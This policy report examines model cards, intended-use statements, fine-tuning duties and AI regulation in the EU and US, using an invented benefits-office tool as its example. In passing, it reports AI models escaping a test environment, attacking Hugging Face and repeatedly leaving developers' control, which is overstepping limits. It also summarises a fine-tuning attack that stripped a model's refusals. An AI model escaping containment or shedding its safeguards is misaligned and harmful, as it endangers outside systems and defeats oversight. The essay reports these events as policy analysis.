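Reuel and colleagues argue that forms for documenting tests by hand have failed to catch on partly because they duplicate work. Their service therefore uses benchmark descriptions written by software. A program collects material from papers, catalogues and model-sharing sites, a language model arranges it into a card, and a further step checks the card against its sources.

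A language model may fill an empty field with something that sounds right. If a developer asks one to complete the "languages tested" field for Qwen3-4B-Base, it might enter "119" because the release material mentions 119 languages, but that is the number in the training data. A reader of the card would have no reason to doubt it. The language model could just as easily invent a missing temperature, because a few values are common and any of them would look plausible.

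The generated cards that Toma, Grewal and Bezemer studied differed most from the originals in sections such as caveats, the sections a buyer most needs to trust. But the team measured similarity in meaning, so the results don't show how many statements were false. A generated caveat that differs from the original can still be correct, and a close match can be useless if the original was poor.

Language models are still useful for copying documented facts, such as a release date or a benchmark score. A developer can make this safer by requiring a source passage for every field, or the words "not documented" where none exists. The person who ran the tests should write the limitations and approve the link between each intended use and its test. An automatic check against the sources can catch a wrong number, but it can't detect a weakness that nobody recorded.

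### One complete entry

The table below is a complete entry for the invented benefits model's Polish drafts. The developer would write a separate entry for each other language. A company with a general-purpose model could write one for each class of use, and should write "not tested" in the result field where it has no test.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Stated use | Drafting replies in Polish to written questions about housing, child and disability benefits. A caseworker who reads Polish checks every draft. |
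| Claim and pass mark | Fewer than 1% of drafts contain a serious error, and at least 95% are usable after light editing. The developer set both marks before testing. |
| Model | Version 2.1, with the office's standard instructions and search of its published rules switched on. No access to case files. |
| Material | 459 letters drawn at random from those the office received in Polish between January and June, with personal details removed. The developer had no access to them before the test. |
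| Settings | The product's normal temperature, reasoning effort and answer limit, listed in an attached file. One draft per letter. |
| Scoring | Two caseworkers marked each draft separately, using written definitions of a serious error and a usable draft. A third settled disagreements. They checked all 459 drafts for serious errors and a random 200 for usability. |
| Result | No serious errors in 459 drafts, so the true rate is below 1% with 99% confidence. Of the 200 drafts, 192 were usable: 96%, with a 95% confidence interval of 92.3–98.0%. |
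| Source | The benefits office ran the test in July. The developer paid for the caseworkers' time but did not mark any drafts. |
| Limit | The share of usable drafts could be slightly below 95%. The result describes drafts before review and does not cover failed searches, scanned letters or appeals. Rare kinds of question may have a higher error rate. The office must repeat the test after a change to the model or the benefit rules. |

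## What happens when others build on the model or use it differently

A test record describes one version of a model doing one job, with particular instructions and tools. Once the developer releases the model, other people can change any of these. A software company may retrain it or connect it to a database, and customers may use it in ways nobody planned.

### What each party knows and can test

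Suppose a software company builds the benefits tool on another developer's model and sells it to the benefits office. No single party can see everything that affects the letters.

| Party | What it knows | What it can test | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How it trained the model, and which tests the model failed | General abilities, refusals, severe risks | What the office does with the drafts |
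| Software company | The instructions, search tool and filters it added | The finished tool, on sample letters | The model's training data, or how carefully caseworkers read |
| Benefits office | The benefit rules, the letters and its own staff | Drafts for real letters, and how many errors caseworkers catch | What changed in the latest version of the model |
| Claimant | Their own circumstances | Nothing in advance | That a model drafted the reply, unless someone tells them |

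The office can test the stated use better than the software company or the model's developer can, but it is the least able to explain a failure. If the Polish drafts suddenly get worse, the office can measure the drop, but only the software company knows that it switched to a newer model that week, and only the developer knows how the training changed.

Developers also can't easily learn how others use their models. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, notes that a company offering a general-purpose system through an API may be unable to monitor everything its customers do with it, and may have little idea how they use it even when there are few of them.

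Schnurr also describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk and another uses that estimate to decide when to alert the ward. An update makes the risk estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The alert system was set up for the old estimates, so it may now perform worse even though it has not changed. Any product that combines several models could have this problem, so a better score for one model is weak evidence that the whole product has improved.

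### How Meta's Llama 4 card passes testing to builders

Meta's model card *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* describes a model with downloadable weights, released in April 2025. It lists 12 supported languages, although the training data covered 200. Builders may **fine-tune** the model (train it further on their own examples) for other languages, but they are responsible for doing so safely. The list includes four of the benefits office's five languages but not Polish, so a company that built the tool on Llama 4 would have to confirm for itself that the Polish drafts were good enough.

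The card also states that Meta tested the model's image understanding with up to five images at a time, and that anyone who wants to use more should do additional testing. Stating the limit this way is helpful because builders can see exactly where Meta's evidence stops.

Another, much vaguer instruction is that builders should perform "safety testing and tuning tailored to their specific applications of the model" before deploying any application, according to the text quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' policies. The card sets no minimum standard for these tests, so a company that tried 20 prompts and one that tried 2,000 could both say they had followed Meta's advice.

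It makes sense to divide the work because the software company knows more about benefits letters but would struggle to run some of the tests Meta did, such as whether the model could help with weapons or cyberattacks and whether it posed risks to children. But a builder may assume that the developer's safety tests cover more than they do, especially if it has never tested a model before.

### What EU law requires at the handover

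EU law requires developers to tell builders about the model's capabilities and limitations and to keep that information up to date, as CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains. Companies that sign the transparency chapter of the voluntary code of practice also commit to answering builders' requests for further necessary information within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. The software company could ask whether the developer had tested Polish, for example. Meta declined to sign the code, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports, so companies building on Llama cannot rely on that deadline.

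A builder takes on much heavier duties if its product is high-risk. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company can take on these duties without making any technical change. Anyone who changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk becomes its **provider**, the party legally responsible for its testing and documentation. Schnurr gives the example of a company that uses a general-purpose chatbot to filter job applicants.

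The benefits office could become a provider in the same way once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. This could happen if caseworkers began pasting in claimants' details and asking whether they qualified, and the office adopted this as its normal practice. Assessing whether someone qualifies for public benefits is a high-risk purpose, while drafting replies to general questions is not.

A tool that only helps a person decide is harder to classify. The European Commission published draft guidelines on this in May 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), pointing a person to relevant data could count as preparatory work, which is exempt, but a specific recommendation could not. Schnurr describes a less clear case, in which personnel staff rank applicants themselves but use a general assistant to summarize and compare the CVs. He warns that a low threshold could turn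 many ordinary users into providers. Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in a high threshold, are among the companies that supported or contributed to the series his paper belongs to, though a small employer would have the same worry.

When a new provider takes over, the original provider must help it. Under the 2026 amendments, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing (Council of the EU, 2026). The original provider does not have to provide this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

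The draft guidelines give companies another reason to write such an exclusion, because a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses. A one-sentence exclusion can therefore protect a company from both the high-risk rules and the duty to help. The exclusion is a useful warning, but the system may still answer questions about eligibility, and an office that ignores the warning will have less help testing the answers.

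A supplier that rules out high-risk uses may still have duties under a separate rule. Companies that supply parts for a high-risk system must agree in writing with its provider on the information and technical access they will give. The amended rule names AI models, and its exception for open-source suppliers does not cover general-purpose models. It has no exception for suppliers that have ruled out high-risk uses, and Schnurr considers it unclear whether they would still have to help the provider.

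According to Osborne Clarke, the organisation using a high-risk system also has duties. It must monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months and report serious incidents. If it has reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also inform people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

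Public bodies must usually also assess the effects on people's rights before they first use the system. They describe how and how often they will use it, whom it may affect, what could go wrong and how people will oversee it. If any of this changes, they must update the assessment. The assessment contains much of what a good intended-use statement needs, written by the organisation that knows the circumstances best. An office that uses the system only to draft replies would not have to write an assessment.

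### When changing the model creates new duties

A builder that changes the model itself can become the provider of a general-purpose model, but under the European Commission's guidelines this applies only to changes that significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The practical test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used for the original training. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, builders will meet this test only in exceptional circumstances.

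Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion tokens. If each token takes about the same amount of computing in later training, a builder would need more than 13 trillion tokens of its own to cross the threshold. A company that fine-tuned the model on 100 million tokens, or very roughly 750 novels, would use one 400,000th of the original computing.

According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the guidelines set fixed thresholds for when a builder cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model. The threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. Even a builder above the threshold has to document only its own modification.

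The high threshold spares thousands of small companies from documenting a model they barely changed. But the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its behaviour has changed. In a 2023 experiment, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples for less than $0.20, after which it complied with nearly any harmful request. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless examples also weakened its refusals, though less severely.

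GPT-3.5 Turbo is a very old model, so the experiment doesn't show how easily a builder could do this to a current one. A developer that hosts its model can also inspect the training examples and test the resulting model before anyone uses it, but it can't do either once people have downloaded the weights.

Builders should run the same safety tests before and after fine-tuning. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on old benefits letters, and the share of usable drafts rises from 91% to 95%, but the number of dangerous requests the model answers rises from 6 to 30 out of 300. If the company measured only the drafts, it would think fine-tuning had simply improved the model.

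### What people actually use chatbots for

Many uses change without anyone modifying the model. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a 2025 study by OpenAI and a Harvard economist examined 1.58 million ChatGPT messages from logged-in adults on consumer plans, drawn at random from over 1.1 million conversations. Practical guidance made up 29% of the messages, including tutoring at about 10% of the total, while computer programming made up only 4.2%, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At 2.5 billion messages a day, tutoring would account for about 250 million.

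The companies' descriptions of their models give a different impression. Anthropic's six uses for Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's five strengths for GPT-6 Astra both include coding, but neither list includes tutoring. The comparison is slightly unfair, because these are newer models and the companies also sell them to businesses. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) acknowledges that the company's consumer figures understate use for work and study, because they exclude its coding product, Codex, and its business and education products.

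People also use chatbots to talk about their lives. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that 2.9% of about 4.5 million Claude conversations were for emotional support, advice or companionship. Newer studies of ChatGPT, which use broader categories, find higher shares. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), self-expression made up 16.7% of conversations, compared with 7.5% in OpenAI's worldwide data. Practical guidance made up 14.7%, about half its worldwide share. The Australian conversations come from WildChat, whose users agreed to share their chats in return for free access, so they may not represent Australians as a whole.

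*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) covers 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In every country, most use was personal, and coursework was about as common as paid work. Over three years, conversations that combined a personal disclosure with a practical request grew to at least a fifth of use. People were less likely to hold these conversations in their country's dominant language, so a developer that tests only that language could miss many of the most sensitive conversations. Donors may have withheld their most private conversations, which would make the true share higher.

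| Use that the two companies' lists leave out | Evidence that it is common | What a test should include |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring and coursework | About 10% of ChatGPT messages are tutoring; coursework rivals paid work in four countries | Whether students can solve the next problem alone |
| Personal problems | From 2.9% to a fifth or more of conversations, depending on the study and definition | Long conversations, signs of a crisis, minority languages |
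| Health questions | A recurring topic in the four-country study | People describing their own symptoms |
| Religious questions | A recurring topic in the four-country study | Accuracy across traditions, and whether the model presents one view as the only one |

A developer can learn from such studies which uses to add to its statement, but not whether the model handles those uses well. The studies also cover only chatbots whose conversations someone can collect, so they miss what people do with downloaded models.

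### When to revise the statement and test again

Developers and builders can decide in advance which changes will require new tests. For the benefits tool, the list might look like this:

| Trigger | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New version | The software company switches to a newer model | Compare old and new drafts for the same letters, in every language |
| New tools | The model can now open case files | Test whether it reveals private details or uses the wrong file |
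| New users | Citizens can use the tool directly | Test it with citizens, since no caseworker will correct the answers |
| Common unlisted use | Caseworkers often ask whether someone qualifies | Block the use, or check the legal duties, test it and add it to the statement |
| Incident | A wrong deadline costs a family its benefit | Look for the same error in past replies and add similar letters to the test |

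Changes in how people work matter as much as technical ones. Suppose the drafts just meet the office's 1% limit for serious errors, and 20 faulty letters a month get past the caseworkers. If the office then has them check only one draft in ten to save time, the number will rise to about 92, even though the model has not changed.

A random sample of about 300 requests will probably reveal a given unlisted use if that use makes up at least 1% of all requests. The office should require fewer requests to prompt a response when a use is dangerous than when it is harmless. For example, it should respond if it finds a few requests about eligibility, but probably doesn't need to for a few birthday poems.

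Repeating the test for serious errors in all five languages would take caseworkers about 230 hours. Schnurr explains that EU product guidance allows companies to skip tests of anything a modification didn't affect. This works well when the software company adds a button, but nobody can say with confidence what a new model leaves unaffected. The office would do better to negotiate a contract that lets it keep each version for a fixed period, say six months, and test the next one before switching.

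Small updates can also add up. If each of six updates lowers the share of usable Polish drafts by half a percentage point, the share falls from 96% to 93%, below the 95% bar, even though no single update looks alarming. Schnurr suggests that regulators consider periodic checks of such cumulative changes in high-risk systems, but acknowledges that the checks would add to companies' work. A benefits office could run its own check once a year by comparing the current version with the one it first approved.

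### "Substantially modified" in California

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law does not define the phrase. Large developers must address in their frameworks what triggers updates and required disclosures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), so in effect each sets its own threshold. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so they may have no written threshold.

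The companies' releases are only indirect evidence of how they interpret the phrase. Anthropic published new system cards for Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and OpenAI published one for GPT-6.2, so both companies document at least some releases that change only the number after the decimal point. But they may do this for customers rather than because they think the law requires it. The cards also don't show whether a change without a new version number could fall under the phrase.

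Some changes would be substantial by almost any definition, such as further training that makes a model much better at designing pathogens. Others are harder to judge. If a developer loosens a filter that blocks help with cyberattacks, the risk may rise even though the model's weights stay the same. If the developer adds support for ten languages, the published list of supported languages becomes inaccurate, but the catastrophic risks may hardly change.

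EU law counts a developer's later training of its model as part of the same model's life, never as a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), but the developer must keep the documentation up to date. California could get a similar result by treating a modification as substantial if it makes any statement or test result in the existing report materially inaccurate. Developers would have to publish more often, but a short correction would be enough for most changes.

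## Who checks the statements and tests, and who could block a release

A developer that publishes a vague statement, or never corrects an outdated one, faces consequences only if somebody notices and has the power to act. In China, most public chatbots must pass a security assessment before release. In the United States and the EU, no authority has to approve a foundation model before its release, and the people there who can examine a model closely often have no power over its developer.

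| Checker | What it can examine | What it can compel | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public, including watchdog groups | Published documents and the released model | Nothing | No |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever the developer shows them | Nothing beyond their contract | No |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Whether a company's safety controls work | Nothing by law | No |
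| US government testers | Models that companies choose to submit | Nothing | No |
| State attorneys general | Company records, by subpoena | Penalties and changes of practice, if a court agrees | Only through a court |
| European Commission, through its AI Office | The technical file and the model itself | Documents, access, corrections, fines | It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

### What each checker can see and demand

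Members of the public can read a transparency report and try the released model, which is a useful check on ordinary uses. If a developer recommends its model for tutoring, a teachers' association could give the model 300 mathematics questions in Polish and publish the score. But the association couldn't see the developer's private tests, and pupils might already be using the model by then.

Outside evaluators often get access to a model before its release, but the developer chooses them, decides how long they have to test it, and may control what they publish. Under SB 53, a large developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

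US government testers also depend on the developer's consent. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the White House reviewed a voluntary testing framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in August 2026. Companies can submit an advanced model up to 30 days before its public release, but they can also skip the tests or release the model despite a worrying result. Government experts may still find things that private testers would miss, since some know classified details about weapons.

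State attorneys general can demand records. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

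A subpoena doesn't guarantee useful answers. Bonta later alleged that OpenAI had responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

The European Commission has the widest powers. Under the AI Act, it can require a developer to hand over its documentation. If the documents don't show whether the developer has complied, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, the Commission can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the developer to correct a breach, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

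Downstream developers can also complain to the AI Office, for example if a supplier refuses to provide the documentation that the Act requires. Such complaints will usually concern a model that is already on sale.

### What a breach costs

SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can seek it, and only from a large frontier developer. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

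New York's RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The EU can also impose these fines for supplying incorrect information or refusing access to a model.

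Illinois adds yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. Auditors can find a problem before anyone complains, whereas an attorney general usually needs a reason to investigate. But the Illinois law is mainly about catastrophic risk, so its auditors are unlikely to check whether a model tutors well.

None of these sanctions is well suited to an unsupported claim about ordinary use, such as a claim that a tutoring model works in 30 languages when it was tested only in English. SB 53's narrow ban on false statements would not cover that claim. The Commission could obtain the test record and see that the other languages were untested, but it would have no minimum number of languages to enforce.

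General consumer law may be more useful here. California's unfair competition law covers misleading business statements on any subject, with civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Courts can count a separate violation for each person affected, so the total can exceed SB 53's maximum. The state would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead people, which is harder if the developer wrote only that the model "supports" 30 languages.

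### The record so far

In 2025, before SB 53 applied, several developers published their models' documents after release or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available as an experimental model in March and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, explaining that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card about six weeks later, in August.

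SB 53 might not have prevented all three. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much computing it used to train GPT-4.1, so outsiders can't tell whether the model would have crossed the law's threshold. Google might have argued that the law exempts experimental releases because their main purpose is evaluation, but that argument would be weak for a model the public could use.

The most detailed allegations under SB 53 concern OpenAI. In May 2026 the company published the framework that the law requires. It says OpenAI will assess each new model for four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, the company is to assign the model a tier from one to three.

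The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI then broke California's AI safety law at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September gave no tiers. OpenAI had tested the later two models under an older internal framework that, according to the Midas Project, has no assessment for loss of control.

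OpenAI replied that it is "confident" in its compliance. It said the older framework remains the foundation of its work on serious risks, and that the newer one explains how its practices fit regulatory requirements. Outsiders can easily verify that OpenAI hasn't published the tiers, but they can't tell whether it assigned them internally. An attorney general could find out with a subpoena.

The group had made a different complaint in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as a high cybersecurity risk. It argued that OpenAI had left out safeguards its own rules required at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. Both disputes are about what a company's own document commits it to. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune, "It's totally up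 to them to choose what the rules are."

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the Hugging Face attack it urged California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

California's main case against OpenAI rests on older laws. Attorney General Bonta sued the company on 16 November 2026, and the title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards. It also states that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

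OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The attack happened during testing, so a report due only at release would not have warned anyone about it. The case still shows that misleading claims about a model can lead to a lawsuit under ordinary business law. Barmann reports that Florida's attorney general had also sued OpenAI in June, contending that it released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe. That suit bears more directly on whether a developer needs evidence before it offers a product.

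The European Commission does not appear to have fined any developer of a general-purpose model by early December 2026. It had held the power to impose fines for only four months, so their absence is weak evidence of either good compliance or lax enforcement.

### What the White House Accord adds

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document describes four layers of control:

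- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

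The Accord originally set no deadlines. On 3 December the White House announced that each company would form its internal team, hire its auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

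A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, even if the auditor has not examined anything. The company also chooses the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid offending it. The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. The administration's AI task force had already told companies in October to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

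The Accord could still accomplish something that California's SB 53 doesn't, because SB 53 doesn't require audits. If the companies keep their promises, outsiders will begin examining their controls about a year before Illinois requires audits. The board committee may also matter, because a director who has read that a safeguard failed will find it harder to claim ignorance later.

As reported, none of the four layers concerns intended use. The White House statement describes controls that check models' alignment in critical areas and ensure that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor could approve all of these controls at a company whose tutoring claims are untested. Monitoring after release might reveal unexpected uses, but these accounts describe no requirement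 for a company to add them to its intended-use statement.

### The case for approval before release

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, compared foundation models with drugs and medical devices in *Safe before sale* (2023). The US Food and Drug Administration can examine a company's evidence directly. The institute recommended a similar approach for foundation models, with approval before release, continuing checks afterwards and independent access for evaluators.

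The main attraction of an approval rule is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under a disclosure rule, somebody else has to notice a gap and show that it matters, usually with less information than the developer has. An approval rule also applies before anyone is hurt. That matters most for downloadable models, since a recall order can't delete the copies people already have.

Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* scored SB 53 against ten principles and rated it no higher than "partial" on any of them. It found that the law provides "disclosure of intentions", with no power to prohibit deployment, no independent audits and no dedicated regulator. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, included all three, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The scoring framework gives higher scores to verified controls, so a law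 built on disclosure was bound to score poorly, but the gaps it identifies are real.

Pressure for binding federal rules grew after the incidents of summer 2026. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies, 20 organizations in all, asked for mandatory government standards and mandatory independent audits. They argued that voluntary disclosure reveals only what companies choose to share.

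Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were already negotiating a bill that came close to a permission rule. It would require developers of the most capable models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the negotiators had not published any text or settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

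When the government has only a power to block, a model can be released unless officials object, so an understaffed agency lets most models through, whereas it would delay them all if each release required its approval. A blocking power also works only if officials see the model early enough to object, so a rule giving testers compulsory access before release could matter as much as the power itself. Klobuchar said any deal had to make developers work with government experts to test and verify their models.

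By the end of September the talks had stalled. Cruz said that committee action could come only after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had been pressing for a vote on a separate AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A Republican objection then blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, who promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). As of mid-November, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law.

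A federal law might also weaken the rules on intended use. In the United States, the general duty to publish a frontier model's intended uses comes from state law. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, and a House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress replaced those laws without a similar duty, developers could stop publishing the statements even as the government gained the power to block a dangerous model.

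### The case for disclosure

After vetoing SB 1047, California's governor asked a group of experts for advice on frontier AI. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended starting with better information, through public transparency, outside evaluation, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. It argued that policymakers know too little about how companies build and test their models, and that evidence from disclosure would help them write better rules. It added that transparency works best when somebody can verify what companies publish.

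Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* makes a more market-minded version of the argument. The foundation, which favours limited government, prefers rules that respond to demonstrated risks over rules for hypothetical ones. It notes that there are no agreed standards for dangerous AI behaviour. This is a serious problem for an approval system, because officials need a standard to decide which models to approve, and a poor standard could block useful models while letting harmful ones through.

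Mistakes in disclosure requirements are also easier to correct. A legislature can replace a required field that turns out to be useless, with little harm done. A mistaken refusal keeps a product from everyone who would have benefited, and they may never know it.

Reason acknowledges that reports may become a formality. Large developers must send California regular summaries of their risk assessments even when nothing has changed, and the state may file them away without learning anything. Reason expects that legislators may then turn to stricter regulation. The complaint that OpenAI's cards omit its own risk tiers suggests that a company can also publish hundreds of pages without including the information a reader is looking for.

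### Cost, speed, skill and scale

Disclosure demands less of developers than approval does, but it leaves some of the checking to readers. If 1,000 schools each spend a working day trying to find out whether a model is suitable for tutoring, they spend 1,000 days in total, probably more than a competent regulator would need to test it once and publish the answer. Approval is therefore easiest to justify where many buyers face the same question and few can answer it themselves. For an unusual use with one expert customer, it would mostly duplicate that customer's own tests.

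The slowness of drug approval is a strong reason not to copy it. The US drug regulator aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug about ten months after accepting it for review. If OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 had entered such a review in June 2026, the decision would have come in April 2027, about seven months after the release of GPT-6 Astra. A fixed 30-day review would fit the industry's schedule much better. It could cover specific dangers, such as help with a cyberattack, but would be too short to show whether pupils who use an AI tutor learn more over a school year.

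Both approaches need skilled officials, though approval needs them sooner. The UK's AI Security Institute has found serious weaknesses in unreleased and recent models, so governments can build capable testing teams. But those teams choose what to examine. An approval authority would have to judge every model that the law covers, including those in fields where it has no expert. If it hired from the companies it regulates, it would gain knowledge but lose some of its independence.

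The effect on small developers depends on where the threshold lies. At 10^26 operations, the law covers very few small companies. But Reason cites an estimate that the efficiency of training methods often doubles every 16 months. At that pace, after 32 months a developer could match a model trained at today's threshold with a quarter of the computing, and the law would not cover the new model. A lower threshold would cover it along with many harmless ones, and a review fee that Google could easily pay could ruin a university laboratory.

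A developer that publishes a model's weights can't stop anyone from using it for medical advice, so an authority would achieve little by approving the model for tutoring alone. The authority can still sensibly ask whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

For products, approving each use separately looks more practical. An authority could examine a benefits tool or a medical assistant with its actual instructions, users and safeguards, and exempt low-risk uses such as writing birthday poems. The EU's delayed rules for high-risk systems are a partial precedent, although they mostly let providers assess their own systems. US medical device regulation goes further, because a regulator reviews many products before they reach the market.

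The workload would be large but not unreasonable. If six developers each released four models a year and a regulator examined every model for 12 high-stakes uses, it would conduct 288 reviews a year. If each review took one person eight weeks, the regulator would need about 50 full-time reviewers. Thousands of downstream companies also build products, so a real scheme would need far more staff or a much narrower list of uses.

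General chatbots are the hardest products to fit into such a scheme. A regulator could approve one for tutoring but not for medical advice, but pupils would still ask it about their headaches, and the refusal would have no effect unless the developer blocked those questions. A more workable rule might let chatbots answer general health questions if their test results are published, and require approval only for products that claim to diagnose or treat illness.
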